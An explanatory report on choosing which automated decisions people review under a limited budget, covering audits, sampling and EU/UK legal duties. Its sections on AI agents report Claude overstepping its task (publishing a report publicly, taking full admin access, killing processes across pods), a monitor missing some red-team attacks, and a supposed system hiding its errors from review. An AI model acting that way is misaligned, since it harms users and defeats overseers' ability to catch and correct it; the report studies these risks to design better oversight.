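# Choosing which automated decisions people should review when there are too many to review them all

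## What a limited review budget can and cannot do

Selective human review means having people check some of an automated system's decisions and leaving the rest unchecked. Banks use it when software approves card payments, social media companies when software removes posts, and tax agencies when software screens returns. A newer use is checking the decisions of AI agents, which are programs built on language models that take actions, such as sending an email or changing code, as well as writing text. In all these settings there are far more decisions than people could review, so a procedure called the selection rule determines which ones they check. The review budget is the number of decisions, or hours of work, that reviewers can handle in a given period.

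The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to file a statement of reasons for their content moderation decisions. In September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* held 3,804,771,378 such statements for the preceding 180 days, or about 21 million decisions a day, 43% of them fully automated. Review teams do not grow fast enough to keep up with such volumes. In Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, Matthew Arthurs gives the hypothetical example of an insurer whose output rises from 1,000 to 5,000 decisions a week once it brings in AI. The review team cannot grow fivefold, so it reviews 10% of the output, and later 5%. His complaint is common. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a US National Institute of Standards and Technology report based on three workshops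 and a literature review, lists scaling human monitoring during rapid rollouts among the barriers that practitioners face.

### One million decisions, two thousand reviews

Suppose a system makes 1,000,000 decisions a day, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are wrong, and people can review 2,000. Suppose also that reviewers recognize every wrong decision they open, although real reviewers miss some. The error rate is at least of a realistic order of magnitude. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) highlights a few kinds of forbidden content that each made up between 0.07% and 0.21% of views on Facebook and Instagram in the second quarter of 2026.

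If the reviewers draw their 2,000 decisions at random, each error has a 1 in 500 chance of being reviewed. They will find an average of 2 errors a day, and none on about one day in seven. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, calculates that after *n* independent cases without an error, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For 2,000 cases the limit is 0.15%, so there could still be as many as about 1,500 wrong decisions on a day when the reviewers find none. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, they would need about 2,995 cases in a row without an error, which is about 1.5 times as many as they can review in a day.

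The reviewers could instead use a risk score, a number that predicts how likely or how harmful an error is in each case, and open the 2,000 decisions that score highest. If one in five of those is wrong, they find 400 errors, 200 times as many as they would expect from a random sample of the same size. Another 600 errors remain among the 998,000 decisions that nobody opened. The reviewers can't learn that number from their own records, which would show the same 400 errors and 1,600 correct decisions whether the unopened decisions contained 60 errors or 6,000.

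Gains of this kind also occur outside invented examples, though they are usually smaller. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a score for how much bias affected each decision of a hiring system. Reviewing the top 5% of decisions by that score found 55% of the candidates whom the system had harmed, compared with 6% for a random 5%. The first 1% of decisions already yielded half of the harmed candidates, so the next 4% added only about five percentage points. With a good score, reviewers find the easy cases quickly, and doubling the budget may do little to catch the errors that the score ranks low. Calculating these percentages requires a test set in which the harmed candidates are known, whereas the operator of a live system knows only of those that reviewers have found.

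### The basic measures

The day's decisions, with review by score, fall into four groups:

| | Wrong | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to review | 400 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| Not sent | 600 | 997,400 | 998,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all decisions that are wrong, here 1,000 in 1,000,000, or 0.1%. Precision is the share of selected decisions that are wrong, here 400 in 2,000, or 20%. Recall is the share of all wrong decisions that the selection rule finds, here 400 in 1,000, or 40%. The 1,600 correct decisions sent to review are false positives, and the 600 missed errors are false negatives. Reviewers can calculate precision from their own work, but to calculate recall they also need the total number of errors, which they don't know.

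A good score can still have low precision, because correct decisions far outnumber wrong ones. The 1,600 false positives are only 0.16% of the day's correct decisions, but they make up four fifths of the reviewers' work.

The same terms also describe the automated system itself, which can cause confusion. When software removes a harmless post, the removal is a false positive of the moderation system, but if a reviewer then catches it, it is a true positive of the selection rule. Meta's published figures concern the moderation system. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company samples the content it has acted on and estimates what share really broke the rules. By mid-2026 Meta put that share at around 91% on Facebook, so roughly one action in eleven was a mistake. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) state that wrongful removals came to less than 0.1% of all content produced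 in one quarter of 2025. The two figures are compatible because the first measures mistakes as a share of actions taken and the second as a share of everything users posted.

Prevalence also depends on what one counts. Facebook (2019) defined it as a share of views, so a forbidden post that a million people see counts far more than one that nobody opens. Where errors are rare, a small rate of labeling mistakes can badly distort the measurement. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that, at a prevalence of 0.1%, a labeler who wrongly marks 0.1% of acceptable items makes about half of the reported violations false. In the running example, a random sample of 2,000 would then show 2 real errors and about 2 false ones, and the estimate for the day would double.

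### Catching errors and measuring how many remain

Review is therefore meant both to catch errors, so that somebody can stop or repair them, and to measure how many there are, including those nobody has caught. Choosing decisions by score works well for catching errors, but the operator can't use it alone to estimate how many remain among the unreviewed decisions. A random sample catches almost none, but the operator can use it to estimate the number of errors in the whole million.

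Large public agencies use separate reviews to measure errors and to catch them. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), which came out of a joint project with the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), describes the agency's two kinds of audit. The National Research Program examined about 15,000 returns a year, drawn at random within groups of taxpayers, to estimate how much tax people underreport. Operational audits target returns with a high predicted chance of a large correction, and the IRS does not use their results for the estimate. The IRS also uses data from the random audits to train the risk score for the operational ones, so cutting the random audits would eventually make the operational audits less effective too.

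Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, divides the work in a similar way. According to MedPAC (2026), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, some contractors investigate suspicious claims and carry out targeted audits, while a separate program measures the rate of improper payments. That program reviews a random sample of about 37,500 claims in each reporting period. The *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)* page from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, reports that 6.55% of payments, or $28.83 billion, were improper in fiscal year 2025. The meaning of such a rate depends on what counts as an error. CMS (2026) warns that the CERT rate does not measure fraud, and MedPAC attributes most of the errors to insufficient documentation.

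In content moderation, the same distinction between what is caught and what is missed emerged after some years of reporting catches. Of the hate speech that Facebook removed, its own systems found over 97% before any user reported it (Facebook, 2021). The company acknowledged that this figure "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and treated prevalence as the more important number.

Henderson and colleagues used IRS data from 2006 to 2014 to test whether the same audits could both raise revenue and estimate underreporting. When they always picked the returns with the highest predicted correction and used a model to estimate the rest, revenue was good but the estimate of underreporting was substantially biased. Even a small share of random picks greatly reduced the bias, though without any guarantee of removing it. They then designed a method that selects returns at random, with a higher chance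 for riskier returns, and weights each audited return by one divided by its chance of selection. This correction, called inverse-probability weighting, makes the estimate right on average. Revenue was comparable to that of the other methods, but the estimate was noisier.

In the running example, the estimate of total errors varies widely from day to day. Suppose reviewers check a random half of the 2,000 top-scoring decisions and use their other 1,000 reviews on a random sample of the remaining 998,000. They find about 200 errors in the top group, and each counts double, which gives 400. Each error they find in the larger group counts as 998, but they find an average of only 0.6 a day there. On more than half of all days they find none and estimate a total of about 400, while on most other days they find one and estimate about 1,400. Over many days the estimates average to the true total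 of 1,000, but the reviewers catch only about 200 errors a day instead of 400.

Dobi and colleagues run a weighted scheme of this sort at Pinterest, and it has produced daily estimates for over a year. It works there partly because a language model labels the samples at less than a tenth of the cost of human labeling. Even so, they report that very uneven scores make the estimate less precise, so weighting reduces the conflict between the two jobs but does not remove it.

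*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) shows that no calculation on the data a fraud team has today can establish how many of its current automated decisions are wrong. The data are consistent with every decision whose outcome is still unknown being right, and also with every one being wrong. Any guarantee about current errors therefore rests on an assumption that links the cases with known outcomes to the others. Random audits make such an assumption much easier to defend, but they take time from the same analysts who review cases. In Deng's simulations on fraud data, sparse auditing delayed when the evidence justified automation, and heavy auditing eventually increased the total workload.

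### Three families of selection rule

Selection rules differ in what their designer must know beforehand. A random audit selects decisions at random, each with a known probability. The designer needs a complete list of the decisions and control over the draw, but doesn't need to know what an error looks like.

Risk scores and triggers both depend on knowledge of past or expected errors. A risk score is built from earlier cases that someone has labeled right or wrong. A trigger is a fixed condition, such as a payment above $10,000, so someone has to be able to say in advance which conditions are dangerous.

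Anomaly detection picks out cases or patterns that differ from what is usual for their group, whether or not they are harmful. It can work without labeled errors, but it needs a record of normal behavior and a decision about how large a difference deserves attention, both of which take work. Participants in workshops reported by Rao and colleagues asked whether anyone had established performance baselines for deployed AI systems, and saw setting thresholds for deviation as the next step.

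An alert is a case that a score, trigger or anomaly detector flags. The families miss different errors. If 100 of the day's 1,000 errors are of a kind nobody has seen before, a score trained on older errors may rank all 100 near the bottom. An anomaly detector will catch them if they cluster, say as 100 refunds to one account, but probably not if they are spread over 100 accounts. Random audits of 2,000 decisions will find one about every five days, which is slow but works whatever form the errors take.

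### Review before and after a decision takes effect

Blocking review happens before a decision takes effect, and after-the-fact review happens once it has. If the 2,000 top-scoring decisions wait for a reviewer, people stop 400 errors before they cause harm but delay 1,600 correct decisions. If the same reviews take place the next morning, no decision is delayed, but the 400 errors can cause harm overnight. That may be tolerable for a wrongly removed post, which a moderator can restore.

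Other actions cannot be repaired afterward. *LatentRiskBench* (2026), a test of risks in companies' AI agents, describes a routine step in an email campaign that becomes dangerous only because the draft contains internal prices and is being sent to an outside marketing platform. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people have to supervise agents while they work, because agents' mistakes can be serious or irreversible and checking only the outputs misses some of them.

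An automated reviewer, a model that checks decisions before or instead of a person, can reduce how many decisions have to wait for human review. The audit in *LatentRiskBench* added a median delay of 0.43 seconds per action and cost $0.0028 per action, which would come to $2,800 a day for a million daily decisions. *LatentRiskBench* suggests checking actions with outside effects before they happen, and lower-risk internal ones later or by sampling. However, it tested the audit on stored records and never used it to stop a live agent.

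Human review has a stricter limit when decisions must wait for it. With more than 2,000 such decisions a day, either the queue grows or the reviews get shorter. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), lists oversight saturating faster than people can intervene as one of the failures to expect when many agents interact. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this with two filters on an agent's actions, one that sends a person five actions a day and one that sends five hundred. The second produces the worse outcome because routine requests use up the attention the reviewer needed for the one dangerous action.

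Measuring how often automated decisions are wrong rarely requires holding them until someone reviews them. A random audit of past decisions gives the same estimate whether or not they were held, as long as the records a reviewer needs still exist.

### Where the errors come from

How long a selection rule keeps working depends on why the decisions are wrong. Many errors come from software faults, bad data or unclear policies. Meta reports that a bug briefly more than doubled its false positives in late 2025. Nobody behind such errors is trying to avoid review, so past errors remain a fair guide to new ones until the software or its inputs change.

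Other errors come from outsiders who study the rule and adapt to it. If every payment above $10,000 goes to a person, a fraudster can send $9,900. Meta took down 10.9 million accounts linked to scam centers in 2025, according to the same report, which describes these operations as increasingly sophisticated and industrialized. Against such opponents, a score can lose precision within weeks. If reviewers catch fewer errors, there may be fewer to catch, or the fraudsters may have learned which cases get reviewed.

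A third possibility is that the decision-making system pursues aims of its own and behaves differently where it expects a check. Rao and colleagues cite only indirect evidence for this. Some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may act differently in real use, and practitioners find deceptive behavior hard to detect. Neither observation shows that a deployed system has steered its errors away from review. A system that did so, and could predict which 2,000 decisions would score highest, could get all of those right and make its 1,000 errors elsewhere. Reviewers would find no errors day after day, and their records would look the same as if the system had stopped making mistakes.

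## Decisions that need a person whatever their risk score

A person should review some decisions whatever their risk score, because a single missed error would do too much harm or because the law gives the affected person a right to a human reviewer. Whoever designs the selection rule therefore sets triggers that pick out these decisions first, then uses the score to rank the rest.

### Rare errors with large losses

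Suppose a large automated payment has a 1-in-100,000 chance of an error that loses $10 million, and a small one has a 1-in-100 chance of an error that loses $50. The expected loss, or the probability of the error multiplied by its cost, is $100 for the large payment and $0.50 for the small one. A score based only on the probability of error would rank the small payment far higher, although the large one's expected loss is 200 times as great. If a review costs $5 and always catches the error, reviewing the large payment saves an average of $95 after the cost of the review, while reviewing the small one loses an average of $4.50.

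An average error rate can hide a rise in rare, expensive errors. Suppose a bank's software handles 1,000 of the large payments and 999,000 of the small ones each day. Its average error rate is almost exactly 1%, and the large payments barely affect it. An update then halves the error rate on small payments but raises the rate on large ones tenfold, to 1 in 10,000. The average falls to 0.5%, but expected losses rise from about $600,000 to $1.25 million a day, because the bank now loses $10 million about every ten days instead of every hundred.

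Large payments still need mandatory review when the score multiplies the probability of an error by its cost. Such a score would rank the two payments correctly, but nobody knows the small probability well. By Lonkar's formula, the bank would have to process about 300,000 large payments in a row without an error, over some ten months, to show that the error rate is below 1 in 100,000. The count has to start again after a major change to the software, and the first sign of a worse rate may be the $10 million loss itself. Expected loss also treats one loss of $10 million as equal to 200,000 losses of $50, but a company that can absorb the small losses over several years may not survive the large one.

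### Tests for taking a decision out of the ranking

One test is whether anyone can undo the effect. This often depends on the circumstances as well as the type of action. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, sometimes runs a command that discards every change the programmer has not yet saved to the project's history. The command is harmless if there are no such changes, but it can destroy a week's work. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the software that screens the agent's actions therefore checks the state of the project before evaluating the command.

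The designer also has to consider how much harm a decision could do at worst. Anthropic graded harm by its agent from 0 to 10, with overwriting a scratch file at 0, deleting rows from a live database at 7, and leaking a company's entire source code at 10. An action that is small by itself can score high when an agent repeats it. In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs. A limit on each action would miss such a case, so the designer has to judge the worst case for the whole batch.

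A decision may also cause harm before a later review can correct it. If a company keeps backups for 30 days, it can recover a deleted file only if somebody notices the loss in that time. A moderator can restore a wrongly removed post about a demonstration, but by the day after the demonstration the post no longer serves its purpose. A bank may be entitled to reclaim a mistaken payment but find that the recipient emptied the account within minutes.

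These three tests work best together. Blocking review is for decisions that could do a lot of damage that nobody could repair in time. Sending a routine email is irreversible, but few such emails could do much damage. A large error that staff can fully repair the next morning can wait until then.

If the law gives someone a right to human review, the company can't skip it, even if the decision's score rates it as almost certainly correct. But many laws require a person only when somebody asks for one, so the company has to keep reviewers available but doesn't have to hold every decision for review.

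### Legal duties in December 2026

The strictest European rule covers people who work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. Under the EU's Platform Work Directive, any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account "shall be taken by a human being". Software may recommend a suspension, but a person must decide every case. Workers can also ask for a review of decisions that software made or supported, and the platform must answer within two weeks. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

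The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers far more decisions but has wide exceptions. Article 22, which GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR* reproduces, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A lender using the contract exception could refuse credit automatically, but it would need staff to deal with applicants who object.

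Article 22 may still change. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus originally included a proposal to weaken it. EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that member states left the proposal out of their first compromise draft. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' agreed position on 21 October, and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes negotiations with the other EU institutions as the next step. The existing text applies until those negotiations finish.

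The United Kingdom has already loosened its version. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles, in full effect since 5 February 2026. A significant decision that uses sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, still needs meaningful human involvement unless it meets narrow conditions. For most other significant decisions, a company may rely on software alone if it informs people and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". While the law was still a bill, the Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected that it would remove the right to meaningful human involvement for all decisions that don't use sensitive data. People keep a right to human intervention, but it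 helps only those who use it, usually after the decision has been made.

For online platforms, Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) governs complaints about moderation. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, a platform must reverse an unfounded decision without undue delay and explain the outcome to the person who complained. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not leave them to software alone. An essay on Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that this wording seems to let people supervise the process at a higher level without examining every complaint. If courts and regulators reject that reading, a platform with millions of complaints may have to assign people to examine each one.

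Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand, monitor, override and stop them, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The oversight must be proportionate to the risk, and people generally don't have to review each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum authorities. Because each match needs at least two reviews, 1,000 matches a day would use up a daily capacity of 2,000 reviews.

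None of these Article 14 duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, including biometric identification. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then generally fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly. McClune complains in *AI's human in the loop means you* (2026) that nobody has said exactly who the responsible person is or how companies should organize the work.

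### Appeals as a selection rule

People who appeal choose cases for review, and they often know things that the operator doesn't, such as what they meant by a post. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) counts 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed to the platforms themselves. The platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* calculates a higher rate for the second half of 2025, when very large platforms decided 45.3 million complaints and wholly or partly reversed 39.1%. TikTok, Meta and Google dominated the total. Automattic, which owns the blogging site Tumblr, approved 42% of 8,288 appeals, and a further 10% were duplicates.

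Appeals are a high-precision way to choose decisions for review. Meta estimates that about one in eleven of its actions on Facebook is a mistake, so a reversal rate of 30% to 40% suggests that appealed decisions are wrong three or four times as often as the average action. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different sets of platforms, and because platforms decide these appeals themselves and can get them wrong too.

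Appeals probably have very low recall, meaning they catch a small share of the wrong decisions, because few people appeal. Platforms filed 3.8 billion statements of reasons in about half a year of 2026, so the 45.3 million complaints suggest roughly one complaint for every 80 decisions, although the two counts cover different periods and somewhat different services. Suppose that 90 of 1,000 removals are wrong, 12 people appeal, and 5 of them win because the removal was a mistake. The appeals then have a precision of 42% but a recall of less than 6%.

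Some people don't appeal because they never learn of the decision. A platform can shadow ban a post, showing it to fewer people without removing it, and the author may assume that readers weren't interested. DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* points out that when platforms act against a user's content or account, they must inform the user of the available routes of appeal. Other people know about the decision but lack the time, language skills or confidence to contest it. A company that learns about its errors only from appeals will therefore hear mostly from persistent and well-informed users. The Platform Work Directive partly addresses this by allowing representatives to request a review on a worker's behalf, where national law or practice provides for it.

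Errors in a person's favor rarely lead to an appeal. Fraudsters don't complain when a bank approves their payments or a platform leaves their scam advertisements online, and their victims can object only if they notice. Under the DSA, users can go to an independent dispute body when a platform declines to act on their reports, as DSA Observatory explains, but few disputes of any kind get that far. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that these bodies have reviewed more than 1,800 cases. Rejected job applicants may also have no reason to suspect an error, because they can't see how the software treated everyone else.

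UK law requires human review in one situation where the affected person cannot appeal. Police may withhold information about an automated decision if disclosing it would, for example, prejudice an investigation. If they do, they must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement, even if nobody has asked. The same principle would suit other decisions that stay hidden from the people they affect.

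### Claude Code's auto mode and Meta's reserved decisions

Claude Code used to ask for the user's permission before many of its actions. Users approved 97% of these requests, and Anthropic suspects that many were clicking without reading. In August 2026 the company made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. In this mode, an automated reviewer checks each action and is meant to block those that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. These criteria are close to the tests of reversibility and worst case. They depend mainly on what an action could do, whereas a risk score may depend only on how often similar actions have gone wrong.

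When the reviewer blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The reviewer is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organizations can add their own prohibitions.

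Two incidents at Anthropic show the kind of action the reviewer stops. In one, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, so Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In the other, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account. Both actions served the task Claude had been given, but either could have done serious damage before the next morning's review.

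Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Harmful actions at least as serious as damaging a live database, and not explicitly requested by the user, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, but the automated reviewer also did better in a trial with paid testers.

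When the automated reviewer misses a danger, the action goes ahead without a person being asked. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the reviewer with synthetic attacks that were deliberately harder than ordinary use. The reviewer missed 12% of them at first and 7% after improvements. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on.

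Meta reserves certain types of decision for people. Its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) gives people the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts and the task of informing law enforcement when the law requires it. A report to law enforcement is hard to take back, and someone who loses an account can lose years of contacts or a business. However, the rule on accounts guarantees a human decision only on appeal, so a person may never look at the case of a user who doesn't appeal. The Platform Work Directive, by contrast, requires a person to make the original decision to suspend a worker's account. Meta also leaves "the most complex, high‑impact decisions" to people, but it gives no criteria that would let an outsider tell how many decisions that covers.

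### When mandatory categories use up the budget

The main objection to mandatory review is that its categories multiply. After each incident, somebody proposes that a person check all similar cases in future, and few managers want to be responsible for removing a check. Each category seems to add few reviews on its own. But with a million decisions and 2,000 reviews a day, ten categories that each cover 0.02% of decisions would use all the reviews, leaving none for random audits or for the cases with the highest risk scores. Appeals alone could exceed the number of reviews available. If one decision in 80 led to a complaint, reviewers would face 12,500 complaints a day.

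The likely result is review in name only. Before auto mode became the default, Claude Code asked users to approve nearly everything, which led many of them to opt out of most review. Among its users, 62% had switched off permission requests altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for the agent's system commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off.

It is better to forbid some actions than to review them. If no legitimate task requires an agent to send passwords to a stranger, reviewing each attempt wastes time and risks a tired reviewer approving one. Lawmakers sometimes take the same approach. The 2026 regulation that postponed Article 14 also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems intended to generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Forbidding an action that is sometimes useful also prevents its legitimate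 uses. For example, an agent that may never write to outsiders can't answer customers.

Other actions can be made reversible or smaller. Software can move files to a folder that it empties after 30 days, hold large payments for 24 hours, or save an email as a draft. If the bank's software could pay out only $100,000 a day without approval, a $10 million error would be limited to that amount. The bank could then go back to ranking most of these payments by risk, and keep requiring approval before payment for the few above the cap. Delays and backups help only if somebody finds the error in time, so they still depend on audits and alerts. Legal duties also still apply when an action is easy to reverse. For example, a person has to decide on a courier's suspension even if the platform can reinstate the courier within minutes.

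A clean record is a weaker reason to drop a category from mandatory review than it seems. By Lonkar's formula, even after 3,000 large payments without an error, the expected loss could still be almost $10,000 per payment, far more than a review costs. Reducing the damage an error can do is a better reason to remove the check, because the bank can verify a payment cap or a working backup directly, without waiting years for enough error-free cases.

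## Random audits: estimating the errors nobody has reviewed

A random audit of a few hundred or a few thousand decisions can rule out a high error rate, but estimating a low one precisely takes far more reviews.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose reviewers draw 500 of the day's million decisions at random and find no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^500. At an error rate of 1%, that chance is less than 1%, so the operator can all but rule out a rate that high. At an error rate of 0.1%, the chance is about 61%, so the sample gives little evidence about whether the true rate is above or below 0.1%.

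The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which a random sample would have exactly a 5% chance of containing no errors. For *n* reviews, it is the value of *p* that solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and it closely matches Lonkar's exact formula.

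After 500 clean reviews the limit is 3/500, or 0.6%, so the system could still be making 6,000 errors a day. If reviewers draw 500 decisions every day for a week and all 3,500 are correct, the limit falls to about 0.09%, or roughly 860 errors a day. To lower the limit to 100 errors a day, they would need 30,000 clean reviews, which would take 60 days at that pace.

The rule has long been familiar in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who reported a series of operations without a death or complication, and said it was valid for more than 30 patients. A random audit is stronger evidence than a surgeon's record, because the surgeon's next patients may differ from the previous ones. An audit samples at random from the decisions the operator wants to know about, so the limit holds even if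 all the errors fall within one hour or affect one customer.

The limit is the highest error rate reasonably consistent with the evidence, and the true rate may be far lower. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, warns that using the rule to report how common a side effect is can exaggerate the frequency of one that never appeared in trials. The limit is also valid only if reviewers recognize every error. If they recognize only 80%, then 500 clean reviews provide about as much evidence as 400 would with perfect reviewers, and the limit rises from 0.6% to 0.75%.

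The 3 rises to about 4.7 if reviewers find one error, 6.3 if they find two and 7.8 if they find three. In the running example, the true error rate is 0.1%, so a week's 3,500 reviews will contain 3.5 errors on average. If reviewers find three, their best estimate of the rate is 0.09%, but the upper limit is 0.22%.

### How many reviews a precise estimate takes

An operator who wants to know whether errors have risen by a quarter since last month needs a much larger sample. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, calculated how many randomly drawn cases people would have to label to estimate a rate to within a given percentage of its true value, with 95% confidence:

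| True rate | Within 20% | Within 10% | Within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 865 | 3,458 | 13,830 |
| 1% | 9,508 | 38,031 | 152,122 |
| 0.1% | 95,941 | 383,762 | 1,535,047 |

At 2,000 reviews a day, estimating an error rate of 0.1% to within 20% would take every review for 48 days. Estimating it to within 5% would take more than two years, and the operator would probably have replaced the software by then.

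For rare errors, the precision of an estimate depends mainly on how many errors the sample contains. Every sample in the "within 20%" column contains about 90 to 100 errors, and *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) gives the same rule of thumb from YouTube, where a margin of 20% requires roughly 100 violating videos. The most efficient way to improve an estimate is therefore to draw a sample that contains more errors, as long as the calculation corrects for some decisions being more likely to be drawn than others.

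### Stratified and weighted sampling

In stratified sampling, the operator divides the decisions into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. Suppose a bank's software makes 1,000 decisions, and a risk score puts 100 of them in a high-risk group and 900 in a low-risk group. Reviewers find 10 errors in a sample of 50 high-risk decisions and 1 error in a sample of 45 low-risk decisions. Treating all 95 reviews alike would give an error rate of 11.6%, which is far too high because the high-risk group makes up over half of the reviews but only a tenth of the decisions.

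Inverse-probability weighting corrects this. Each high-risk decision had a 1 in 2 chance of selection, so each error found in that group counts as 2. Each low-risk decision had a 1 in 20 chance, so each error found there counts as 20. The estimate is 10 × 2 + 1 × 20 = 40 errors, or 4%.

The estimate is right on average because an error with a 1 in 20 chance of selection adds 20 to the total one time in 20 and nothing the other 19 times, which averages to 1. The same arithmetic works for any selection probability above zero. If the reviewers had skipped the low-risk group, they would have estimated 20 errors whether that group contained none or 900, and no weight could have corrected the estimate. The low-risk group also causes most of the uncertainty. The estimate would have been 20 if reviewers had found no errors there and 60 if they had found two.

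To get the most precise estimate, the operator should assign more reviews to groups that are larger or whose cases vary more. A group needs few reviews for its size if nearly all its decisions are correct or nearly all are wrong. Nobody knows the share of correct decisions beforehand, so Wei and colleagues recommend reviewing a small pilot sample in each group first. In their simulation on 1.7 million online comments, the best designs needed about half as many labels as plain random sampling, but the worst didn't reduce the number needed.

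A selection probability can fall to zero by accident. YouTube uses a classifier's score to decide how heavily to sample each video. Liu shows that the ideal rule for its weighted estimate is to sample videos at each score in proportion to the square root of the share that break the rules. If 4% of videos in one score range break the rules and 0.01% in another, reviewers should sample the riskier range 20 times as heavily. But these shares are estimated from past samples. If a low-scoring range has produced no violations so far, the formula sets its sampling rate to zero, and reviewers never look there again to find violations that would raise the rate.

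Liu's remedy is to draw between 10% and 50% of the sample by plain random sampling. Even at 10%, every video has some chance of selection, and none can count more than ten times as much as it would in a plain random sample. The random share also protects the estimate when uploaders learn to make videos that the classifier scores low. YouTube more than tripled the number of violating videos in its samples and narrowed the margin of error by over 30%.

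Uneven sampling can also make an estimate look more certain than it is. In one of Liu's simulations with 1,000 samples, when reviewers found no violations in the low-risk group, the standard error was about 40% too small on average. On simulated data resembling YouTube's, the usual formula for the margin of error performed poorly until the sample reached about 100,000. Liu got better results with the stratified Wilson interval, which in effect adds a few imaginary cases to each group so that a count of zero isn't treated as certain. An estimate made before all the reviews are finished will be too low if violating videos take longer to verify.

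*Confidence Intervals for Rate Estimation with Importance Sampling in Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how Waymo, which runs driverless cars, samples in two stages to estimate how often rare events happen, such as a car causing a traffic jam. Waymo samples stretches of past driving, replays them in simulation with new software, and automatically flags possible events. It then samples the flagged events for human review. If a stretch had a 1 in 100 chance of being simulated and its flagged event had a 1 in 5 chance of being reviewed, the combined chance is 1 in 500, so the event counts as 500 events if a reviewer confirms it.

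An event that the automatic step doesn't flag has no chance of human review. Chen and colleagues say their estimate therefore assumes that the flagged events include every real one. If the detector misses some kind of traffic jam, the estimate omits it, and the margin of error doesn't account for the omission. The remedy they mention is to give unflagged stretches some chance of review. They also caution that estimates for a mature system are often near zero, which can mislead if the uncertainty is large.

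### Pinterest's daily measurement

Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, measures the share of views that go to content violating each of several policies. Dobi and colleagues, who published the first version of their description in February 2026, combine an item's views with its risk in one formula. Each item gets the weight

*w* = *C*^ν × (*s*^γ + ε)

where *C* is the number of views that day and *s* is a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect the draw. With both at zero, every item has the same chance, and with ν = 1 and γ = 0, only views matter. Pinterest sets both to 1. The small constant ε keeps every item's chance above zero, and an item without a score gets a substitute such as the day's median. An item's chance of selection on each draw, *p*, is its weight divided by the sum of all weights.

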